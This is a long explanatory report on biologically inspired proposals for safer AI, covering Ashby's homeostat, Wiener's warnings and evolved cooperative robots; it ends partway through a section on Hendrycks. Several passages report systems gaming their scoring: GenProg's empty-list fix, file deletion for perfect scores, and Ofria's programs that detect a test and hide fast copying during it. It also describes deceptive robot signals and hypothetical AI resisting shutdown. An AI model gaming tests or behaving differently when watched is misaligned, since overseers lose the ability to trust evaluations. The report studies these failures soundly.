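# The track record of biologically inspired proposals for safer AI architectures

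## What it means to claim that a biological design is safer

Biologically inspired proposals for safer artificial intelligence (AI) copy some feature of living things because their designers expect the resulting machine to do less harm. Researchers have proposed such designs since the 1940s. The features they copied include evolution, innate drives, empathy, the way a body regulates itself, and the pulses that neurons send one another. The proposals share an architecture-level safety claim, which is that a system will be safer because of how it is built, whatever rules or training its designers add afterwards.

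Much of the safety work on today's AI systems happens after a large network has been trained. Chatbot developers, for example, adjust the trained network by having people rate its answers or by giving it written principles to follow. A claim that an architecture is safer is more ambitious. If it is true, some of the system's safety comes from its design and does not depend on how well the later steps go.

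### The inference from living things

The reasoning is that animals and people stay within bounds, cooperate, and cope with unfamiliar situations because of how their brains and bodies work, so a machine that works the same way should do these things too.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) traces these traits to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* makes the same case for general readers. In its example, an image classifier correctly labels a dog in a photograph a chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds faint noise designed to mislead the classifier. A person looking at the altered picture doesn't notice the noise and still sees a chihuahua. Larger datasets and more computing power had not fixed this problem when the essay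 appeared, which suggests that something other than scale makes human vision robust.

So the brain proves that a physical system can have the trait, but it doesn't show which features produce it. According to the same essay, neuroscientists do not know why people resist such images, how they balance competing rewards, or how they simulate other minds to cooperate. An engineer who copies the brain's pulses may have copied the wrong feature, and can find out only by testing the result.

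The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raises this difficulty for kindness in *Niceness is unnatural*. He suggests that people may well model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain easily causes them pain. An AI that represents itself in one format and people in another would lack that overlap, and could go through similar training without acquiring empathy. Kindness also helped human ancestors win allies, but a reputation for honesty can win allies without kindness. Soares offers the account of empathy only as a plausible hypothesis. If it is right, a designer who wants empathy has a reason to copy the human architecture, but will have to closely copy the particular feature that produces empathy.

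### The objection that natural intelligence is not safe

A blunter objection is that human intelligence, the model for these designs, is itself dangerous. In *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Baldi and Segerie point to the wars, genocides, extinctions of other species and weapons of mass destruction it has produced. They find humanity's survival almost miraculous and credit it to layers of defence, each of which has a counterpart in AI.

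| Layer | In human life | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Innate moral sense, empathy, aversion to harm | Architecture with ethical modules |
| Parental | Role models, guidance, filtered experiences | Human feedback, curated training data |
| Constitutional | A few basic moral principles | A short list of explicit principles |
| Social | People watch over those they deal with | AI agents monitor other agents |
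| Transparency | Explanations and arguments | Interpretable models, explicit reasoning |
| Legal | Detailed laws and professional codes | Detailed ethical frameworks and laws for AI |
| Enforcement | Police, prison, armies | Monitoring systems, kill switches |

Only the top row is architecture. Everything in the rows below reaches a person after birth, and the good behaviour that makes people look like a promising model comes from all the rows together. Baldi and Segerie call evolution's record on architecture a "partial success" and take some hope from it that artificial systems can do at least as well. They also note that the parallel is limited, since an aligned brain takes about two decades to produce, compared with about one year for a frontier AI model, and AI systems, unlike brains, can be duplicated exactly.

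Experiments on cooperation suggest how much the lower rows contribute. In a public goods game, each player receives some money every round and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing. *Justine Effect* reports one such experiment, in which average contributions fell from 10.98 Czech crowns to 2.98 within six rounds. When players could punish one another, average contributions started at 11.06 crowns and rose to 12.38.

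Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, ran the game for 40 rounds with 224 students in groups of four. Some groups could pay to fine a player, while others could only send points of disapproval, which cost nobody anything. Contributions rose in both at first. They kept rising in the groups with fines but fell back in the groups with disapproval alone to the level of groups that could do neither. Over the last seven rounds, the groups with fines contributed about 33 lab dollars more per round, out of a possible 80, than the groups with disapproval.

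People also respond quickly to appeals to goodwill without enforcement, but the effect fades. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) had an experimenter read out an appeal to contribute everything for the good of all. In groups with fixed membership, earnings reached 97% of the maximum in the first round after the appeal. By the last round, 19 rounds later, they had fallen to 62%, even though the experimenter repeated the appeal every fourth round. With fines, earnings rose from 64% to 75%. All the players were adults whose upbringing may have affected how they played, so none of these results isolates what is innate.

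Historical homicide rates offer a similar hint on a larger scale. The UK government's *Trends and drivers of homicide* cites data that put the English rate at about 240 per million inhabitants in the 14th century and about 18 in the mid-19th. Human brains can hardly have changed much in that time, so a fall of that size would have to come mostly from what is listed in the lower rows of the table. The figures are shaky, though. In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues doubt that the decline has any substantial empirical basis, because the records have large gaps and the population estimates are unreliable.

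This makes "people are mostly safe, and people have brains" a poor argument for copying brains, though it doesn't refute the inference from biology. A proponent has to say which part of people's good conduct comes from the brain's design, and then show that the design produces the same conduct in a machine without the other influences that act on people.

### Three things "safer" has meant

Proponents have used the word for at least three different properties: resisting bad inputs, limiting what the system pursues, and caring about others.

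Resistance to bad inputs is the easiest of these to measure. The doctored chihuahua is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attack methods. In the leaderboard data that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces, one model correctly classified 93.69% of ordinary test images, and 63.89% when the attack could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

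A robustness score is incomplete without the attack used and the size of the change it was allowed to make to the image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two classifiers that scored 48.4% and 46.0% under PGD100, an attack that adjusts the image in a hundred small steps. Under AutoAttack, with the same limit on the size of the change, their ranking reversed, with the first scoring 42.4% and the second 43.1%.

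A claim that a design is safer may mean that it limits the goals a system pursues. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's situation or action and so determines what learning reinforces. This can go wrong in two ways. In specification gaming, an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for dirt collected could tip out its bag and collect the same dirt again. An agent may also acquire instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, because they help with almost any final goal. In the standard example, a hypothetical machine instructed to make as many paper clips as possible has reason to use all the metal on Earth and to prevent anyone from turning it off.

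Biology offers a different pattern, in which there is such a thing as enough. Homeostasis means keeping a variable, such as body temperature, within a range by correcting deviations. The target value is the set point. Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, break the process into parts that an engineer would recognise:

1. A sensor measures the variable. For temperature, the sensors are in the skin and in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.
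2. Some mechanism supplies the set point, about 98.6°F for the body's core.
3. An error detector compares the measurement with the set point.
4. A controller turns the difference into commands.
5. Effectors carry them out. Sweat glands cool the body, and shivering muscles warm it.

Cruise control in a car works the same way, with the driver's chosen speed as the set point and the throttle as the effector. Animals do much of this regulation through behaviour. Hunger, for example, is a drive, an internal signal that grows with an unmet need and pushes the animal to meet it. It subsides after a meal.

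A machine that stops when it has enough is appealing for safety because it has less reason to seize everything it can. But its set points can change. Modell and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the regulator works properly but its target has risen. A safety engineer would also want to leave out some biological drives. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that any generally intelligent agent needs a hierarchy of drives with self-preservation at its root, and counts dominance-seeking among the drives that grow from it. A designer who copied the whole hierarchy would be deliberately building in the urge to survive that others fear will arise as an instrumental goal. Minai, who favours the comparison with living things, concludes that people should expect no better conduct from such agents than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

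A system cares for others if it gives weight to their welfare in its choices, so that it would avoid harming them even if it would not be punished for doing so. Care is the hardest of the three properties to test, because an agent that helps people in order to earn a reward can look just like one that cares about them.

Evidence that a design has one of these properties is not evidence that it has the others. Perfect eyesight would keep doctored images from fooling the paper-clip machine, but it would also help the machine find metal faster. Cruise control stops calling for more throttle once the car is at speed, but it doesn't account for a person crossing the road. A loving grandparent may send money to a stranger who phones claiming to be a grandchild in trouble, and the deception works because the grandparent's love is real.

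### Tests and verdicts

To show that a biological feature makes a system safer, a researcher needs a matched control, a system that is identical except that it lacks the feature. If a brain-like network resists attack better than an ordinary one, but is also smaller and was trained differently, the researcher cannot tell which difference mattered.

The cooperation experiment by Sparks and colleagues shows both the method and its hazards. To test the effect of sending disapproval, they added groups whose members rated one another in the same way but whose ratings nobody else saw. These groups should have behaved like groups with no ratings, but they contributed more than any others in the early rounds, starting with the first. The researchers then split the groups by date, found that only the first seven showed the effect, and attributed it to chance. Without their other control, the plain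 game, they might have concluded that open disapproval makes people less cooperative.

Four verdicts cover the proposals in the sections that follow:

- Tested and held up: someone tested the safety claim itself against a fair comparison, and the benefit was there.
- Tested and failed: a fair test found no benefit, or a stronger test made an earlier benefit disappear.
- Tested only in part: experiments bear on a piece of the claim. The mechanism may run as described while nobody has measured its effect on safety, or the benefit may have appeared only in a toy world.
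- Never tested: no experiment bears on the claim. This is a gap in the evidence, and it does not count against the idea in the way that a failed test does.

Each verdict applies to the claim as its proponents made it. A design can fail as a safety measure and still be good engineering or good neuroscience.

This report covers eight cases, from the self-regulating machines of the 1940s to current attempts to build empathy into AI. In each case, the proponents made an explicit claim about safety and described a mechanism clearly enough for someone else to describe a test of it. These criteria exclude much brain-inspired AI whose makers promised only better performance, as well as proposals too vague to check. Because the eight cases are not a random sample, the share that succeeded is not an estimate of how often biologically inspired designs work.

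## Ashby's homeostat and the cybernetic idea of self-regulating machines

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House hospital in Gloucester, England, wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn. One of his examples was a kitten that may spit at its first fire or walk almost into it, but later learns to sit where it gets warm without getting burnt. In 1948 Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine that showed a very simple form of this adjustment. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes it as a bulky device made from military surplus parts and traces it to a notebook entry of November 1946. The homeostat belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took its name from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

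### How the machine worked

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing like a needle to either side of a central position. The units affected one another as follows:

1. Each unit put out a current proportional to its needle's distance from the centre. A centred needle produced almost none.
2. The current ran to coils in the other three units and pushed their needles, so every movement changed the forces on all the rest.
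3. Adjustable components set the direction and strength of each connection. With some settings, the needles returned to the centre after a push. With others, each movement made the next one larger and the needles ran away to the side.
4. When a needle swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch on that unit moved to its next position. This gave the unit new connection settings, whose values Ashby had copied from a published table of random numbers.
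5. The switch stepped again every two or three seconds while the needle stayed out of range. When a setting brought the needle back, the switch stopped there.

Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations. Trying them all at one every two or three seconds would take between 9 and 14 days, but runs with one or two units needed only a few steps. In one of these runs, Ashby reversed a connection on a single unit, which made it unstable, and the first new switch position made it stable again. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

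Ashby also tried interference that he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new setting relied on it.

### Ultrastability and the claim about safety

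A simple feedback device such as cruise control can't correct its own wiring. Ashby illustrated this with an automatic pilot, which keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects it backwards, it increases any small roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll was large enough to trip its switches, it would step through new settings until one of them levelled the plane.

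Ashby called a system ultrastable if it has a large supply of alternative settings, discards any setting that drives its main variables to a critical value, and keeps the first one that does not. In an animal, the critical values protect the essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive. The animal has to start changing its behaviour before any of these variables reaches its fatal limit.

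Ashby's biological model for the process was trial and error. He quoted the biologist Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at it, the animal bent aside. If the grains kept coming, it reversed the water current around its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. No response had to be better than the last, because the animal only had to keep trying until one worked.

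Ashby wrote in the book that an engineer must connect an ordinary automatic pilot with care, but "an ultrastable pilot could safely be joined to the ailerons at ...". This amounts to an architecture-level safety claim that a machine built this way will bring its own variables back into range even if its builder has wired it wrongly. The homeostat gives the claim some support through a comparison close to a matched control. A bad setting made the needles run away when Ashby fixed the settings by hand, but they recovered when he attached the stepping switches to the same units.

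But a failed trial on a laboratory bench hurts nobody, while the passengers in a plane would have to survive every wrong setting before the right one. Ashby listed weaknesses that count against the word "safely". The method usually fails where the environment changes suddenly. If one position of the needles released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre, nothing in the machine would steer it clear of that position, and hitting the ground would be a similar change for a plane. The timing of the trials also matters, because switching too soon may abandon a good setting before it has had time to work, and switching too late lets a bad one do damage.

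Ashby also warned that if the critical values are in the wrong place, the system "may seek an inappropriate goal" or do nothing as its essential variables approach their limits. He compared this to the case of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

Ashby's aim was to copy the living brain, so these weaknesses did not count against his machine. If the brain fails in characteristic ways, he wrote, "then I want my artificial brain to fail too". Someone who copies the brain to make a machine safer would copy those failings too.

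### Why the search fails in large systems

The homeostat usually lost its old adaptation when it found a new one. To cope with several environments at once, it needed a single setting that suited them all. Finding one by trial and error could take too long to be useful, since, as Ashby observed, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". He supposed that a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any one environment, and that finding a suitable setting for a single environment takes a second on average. Three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

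Ashby found the same problem when he increased the number of variables. Suppose a system has N variables, each with a chance p of becoming stable in any given second. The chance that all of them do so in the same second is pᴺ, so the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. The wait is far shorter if variables that have become stable can stay that way while the others continue to change. The table gives the results of his formulas for 1,000 variables when p is one half.

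| How the variables settle | Average wait | Result for N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | Roughly 1/p | About 2 seconds |

The book prints 8 minutes and half a second, respectively, for the last two rows, apparently because Ashby multiplied by p where his formulas divide by it. The 2 seconds is the average wait for a single variable, and the slowest of a thousand would take about 11 seconds. Both corrections are small compared with the figure in the top row.

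A large machine that works by this kind of search therefore needs parts that can settle separately, but they can't be completely separate because they have to work together. Ashby's example was a learner driver who can keep a car in its lane until changing gear, when the car seems to head for the pavement. An experienced driver can steer and change gear without either action upsetting the other, and both still serve the same journey. Ashby spent much of the rest of the book on systems whose parts are connected at some times and independent at others.

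A small self-correcting machine is weak evidence for safety claims about a large one. Four magnets may reach a stable setting in seconds, but anyone proposing the same principle for a system with millions of interacting parts has to show that correcting one part will not keep undoing the correction of another.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), contains a more general limit on regulation, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. A regulator faces a set of disturbances and has a set of responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under any one response, the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

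Take a room that would be at 0°, 10°, 20° or 30°C without heating, depending on the weather, and a heater that adds 10° when it is on.

| Unheated room | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 10° |
| 10° | 10° | 20° |
| 20° | 20° | 30° |
| 30° | 30° | 40° |

There are four disturbances and two responses, so any rule for using the heater leaves at least two different room temperatures. For example, switching the heater on at 0° and 20° and off at 10° and 30° leaves the room at either 10° or 30°. To hold the room at 20° in all weathers, the regulator needs four responses: adding 20°, adding 10°, doing nothing, and cooling by 10°.

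The law limits how steady the room's temperature can be, but it doesn't determine whether that temperature is comfortable. The rule that produces the fewest temperatures always leaves the room too cold or too hot. A machine with four stronger settings, adding 10°, 20°, 30° or 40°, could hold the room at a constant 40°.

People do not always need as many responses as an AI system has ways of going wrong, because the law's condition about different outcomes does not always hold. A fuse deals with many different faults by cutting the current, since the outcome is the same each time. A working off switch is similar. The law applies where people want to keep a system running and also keep its effects within narrow limits.

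### Who chooses the variables

Ashby told a reporter that the homeostat was "comfortable" when its magnets were centred. TIME's *The Thinking Machine* repeated the word and described the machine as working out how to get comfortable again. But the central position mattered only because Ashby had built the machine to keep the magnets there. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that the machine's changes are adaptive relative to its essential values. The same process would preserve different values if someone chose them.

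Ashby (1956) was explicit about this division of labour when he turned to social problems in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, where he imagined a machine that would search for a way to organise society. People would first choose the conditions they wanted. Ashby's examples were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would then reject one state of society after another until it reached a stable one that met all three.

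The outcome in this example depends heavily on which conditions are listed. A government could meet these by conscripting the unemployed and putting everyone else under curfew, and the machine would not reject the result. The basic design also connects the machine to the real economy, so people would live through each state that it rejected.

Ashby's experiments therefore tested only part of the homeostat's safety claim. They showed that the device could bring its chosen variables back into range after someone disturbed its wiring. They did not test whether a stable state was good for anyone, and a device made of four magnets was too simple to test that. The same question arises for later learning agents whose rewards depend on keeping variables near a set point.

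### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

According to Haug, Wiener called Ashby's ultrastability, an idea about how purposeful behaviour can come from random change, "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". But Wiener did not treat self-regulation as a guarantee of safety. In a later preface to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of in the first edition had "risen well above the horizon".

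Wiener's fullest warning began as a lecture to American scientists in December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the other main example, a military machine learns from war games because there can't be enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

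Both would now be called specification gaming, though homeostasis would help with only one. A factory that kept its stock near a set point would have stopped making bottles, but a war machine that aimed for a fixed score and then stopped could still reach that score in a disastrous way. Wiener did not discuss this difference or recommend a particular architecture in the article. He advised checking that a machine has been given "the purpose which we really desire", especially when it acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

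Wiener thought that people would often be unable to intervene. They might have the power to turn a machine off but not learn in time that they should. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because no signals report the position of the limbs. He expected the difficulty to grow as machines improved, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

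Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. Wiener had used checkers as evidence because, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes an abridged passage from the reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

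Samuel held to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) was still writing of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's argument does not answer the bottle factory example. The factory can ruin its owner without having a will of its own, by doing exactly what the owner asked for. The subsidiary intentions that Samuel allowed can also cause harm, because a programmer may not foresee everything that follows from the rules. Wiener had addressed the point before Samuel made it. He wrote that people often say nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone in, and take this to mean that they can step in at any time, which does not follow.

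Ashby had already answered a version of Samuel's argument in 1956, the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He imagined choosing between the only two plumbers he knew, then asking his secretary to find the number in a directory of 50,000. His choice between two plumbers led to a selection from 50,000. The homeostat worked similarly. Ashby chose the target and supplied a table of random numbers, but he did not foresee which combination of settings would bring the needles back to the centre.

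## Evolving cooperative agents in artificial life and evolutionary robotics

Like Ashby's homeostat, evolution works by trial and error, but each generation inherits what worked in the last, so improvements can build up. Since the 1980s, some researchers have hoped to evolve cooperative machines without programming rules of conduct into them.

### The case for evolving morality

Wallach (2007), an ethicist, counts evolution among the "bottom up" approaches to machine morality. These rely on learning or evolution to produce good conduct, rather than giving a machine explicit principles to apply, as top-down approaches do. Some evolutionary psychologists think evolution hardwired at least some human moral tendencies. If so, Wallach suggests, engineers may be able to evolve them again in artificial life, meaning populations of programs that copy themselves, vary and compete. He also warns that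 complex agents of any kind are difficult to evolve inside a computer.

Early work used simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Danielson (*Artificial Morality*, 1992) built "moral robots", programs that accepted some moral constraint on their choices. In a tournament of such games, they did better than amoral competitors.

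The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* traces this research to tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in 1984. Axelrod asked experts to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. One of the most successful was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod later let the strategies mutate. The article cautions that tit-for-tat is a rational choice only if enough other players use it, and that infinitely many other strategies are stable in the same sense. It also reports that experiments in this field tend to favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism. This is a limitation for safety because reciprocity protects only those who can return a favour or punish a betrayal.

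Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen developed the bottom-up idea in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, but made only modest claims for it. According to an account of the book in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), machines that combine bottom-up and top-down methods with the sophistication of humans are a long way off. Wallach and Allen aimed to start a discussion about whether a machine with only some of these capacities would be better than one with no sensitivity to ethics.

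The architecture-level safety claim is that agents evolved to cooperate will treat others better than agents without moral capacities, even without explicit rules. Unlike proposals to train empathy into a system, this approach does not specify which mechanism should produce the good behaviour.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the usual method of evolving agents to horse breeding. Just as a breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses, a programmer who wants a robot to walk writes a formula that scores each candidate, called a fitness function, and breeds from those with the highest scores. Unlike a reward function, which shapes what one agent learns, a fitness function determines which agents have descendants.

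Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used this method to evolve simulated robots that looked for food:

1. The program creates a population of 1,000 robots. Each has a genome of 240 bits, which sets the strengths of the 30 connections in a small neural network. The first genomes are random, so the first robots move aimlessly.
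2. The fitness function scores each robot. A robot gains a point for every twentieth of a second it spends at the food and loses a point for every twentieth of a second at a poison source.
3. The program selects the 200 robots with the highest scores as parents.
4. It pairs their genomes, occasionally swaps sections between them, and mutates the result by flipping each bit with a probability of 1%. That changes 2.4 bits per genome on average.
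5. The new genomes replace the old population, and the cycle repeats for 500 generations.

The researchers wrote the scoring rule and the breeding procedure, but they did not write any of the behaviour that evolved.

### Robots that signalled and robots that misled

The robots foraged in groups of ten in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food was a disadvantage, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

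Floreano and colleagues varied whether a colony contained ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether the parents of the next generation came from the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times. As a control, they also evolved colonies whose blue lights did not work.

| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Signals that evolved | Effect of working lights on foraging |
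|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Helpful | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Helpful | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Helpful | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading | Worse |

Clones bred from the best colonies evolved two different signaling codes. In 12 of the 20 runs the robots lit up near the food, and in the other eight near the poison. The food signal led to higher average scores (259.6 versus 197.0), but no run switched codes in the last 200 generations. A change in the signal without a matching change in the response would have ruined the whole system, so evolved cooperation can get stuck in an inferior form.

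Unrelated robots bred for their individual scores tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, the other robots still moved towards blue light. The researchers suggest that this attraction began in the early generations, when the robots flashed at random. More robots gathered near the food, so more of the light came from there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away. The researchers call this strategy deceptive, although the robots, each controlled by a network with 30 connections, do not intend to deceive.

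In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They again used 100 groups of ten robots, 500 generations and 20 runs. In one version, the robots had to flash at random, and their light remained a useful guide to the food. In the other, the flashing could evolve, and the information in the light peaked at generation 16, then fell sharply until about generation 46 as robots evolved to stay dark near the food.

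The robots never stopped signalling completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up beside the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost little by still giving away the food's position. The fitness function counted only time spent at the food and the poison, so it did not reward concealment directly. Concealment evolved because it reduced crowding.

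### Hamilton's rule and the price of altruism

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a costly act of help will spread through a population when

rb − c > 0

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success. The genetic relatedness between them, r, is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals no more alike than two random members of the population. The rule works because a gene for helping can spread through relatives who carry copies of it, even if the helper has fewer offspring.

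The quantities in Hamilton's rule are hard to measure in animals, but an experimenter can set them exactly in robots. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated 200 groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item it delivered or gave it up so that the other seven robots divided a separate reward equally.

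Suppose a robot gains 1 point by keeping an item, or gives the other robots 4 points in total by sharing it, so that c = 1 and b = 4. With a relatedness of 0.75, 3 of those 4 points go, on average, to copies of the sharer's own genome, which is more than the 1 point it gave up. The table applies the rule to three levels of relatedness and gives the outcome for robots with the same ratio of cost to benefit.

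| Relatedness r | rb − c | Sharing after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 4 − 1 = −1 | Almost none |
| 0.25 | 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 0 | About half of all items, as at the start |
| 0.75 | 0.75 × 4 − 1 = 2 | Nearly all items |

Raising the reward for keeping an item reduces sharing. If keeping an item earns 3 points instead of 1, then at a relatedness of 0.25 the result is 0.25 × 4 − 3 = −2, and sharing almost disappeared under those conditions too.

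Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, running each of the 25 combinations 20 times. Altruism always evolved when relatedness (r) was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), which is Hamilton's condition rearranged. The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so the altruism was not reciprocal.

These well-controlled experiments are evidence against the idea that evolution makes agents cooperative in general. The same kind of robot, evolved by the same algorithm, gave helpful signals under one breeding scheme and misleading signals under another. Altruism appeared only when selection favored it. The experiments only partly test the wider safety claim, because the robots helped only other robots in their group, and the arenas contained no people or other outsiders for them to treat well or badly.

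### When the fitness function is wrong

To evolve good behaviour, researchers have to define a score for it, and they often get this wrong. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by digital evolution researchers. Because they asked for surprises, the collection can't show how often such failures happen. However, they think the most common kind of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

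In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move over land. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, expecting limbs or snake-like movements. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring it.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code gave it and its peers perfect scores.

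Charles Ofria's experiment resembles a safety test more closely. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population held steady for a while, then began to rise. The programs had evolved to detect the test by its inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying while it lasted.

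Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

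All these faults were harmless, and researchers corrected most of them, but only after someone noticed that a good score did not mean good behaviour. A developer who discards every AI model that fails a safety test is using a filter like Ofria's first one, and will keep any model that shows the unwanted trait only outside the test.

### Evolutionary search with language models

Recent systems apply evolutionary search to coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and edits software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with a single agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks parents from the archive, and each parent produces a new agent by modifying its own code. The system evaluates the agents on programming benchmarks. Agents make these edits to improve themselves, whereas the changes in Floreano's robots were random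 bit flips. An agent can't edit the procedure that manages the archive and chooses the parents, because it is not part of the agent's code.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with another method for evolving self-improving coding agents.

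These systems select for programming skill, so they do not test whether evolution can produce moral behaviour. Any such search may also favour agents that exploit flaws in the evaluation, as GenProg's programs did. The agents now design their own successors, but people still choose the benchmark and run the search.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries will select for selfish AI systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it.

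Hendrycks's argument begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. He then compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and its design will spread.

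Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature would protect people. He argues that reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer, and notes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection, he argues, would lead AIs to favour one another. He states Hamilton's condition backwards here, but his conclusion also follows from the correct version. An AI and a person share no inherited code, so their relatedness, r, is zero and the rule does not favour costly help between them. Identical copies of an AI would be as closely related as the cloned robots.

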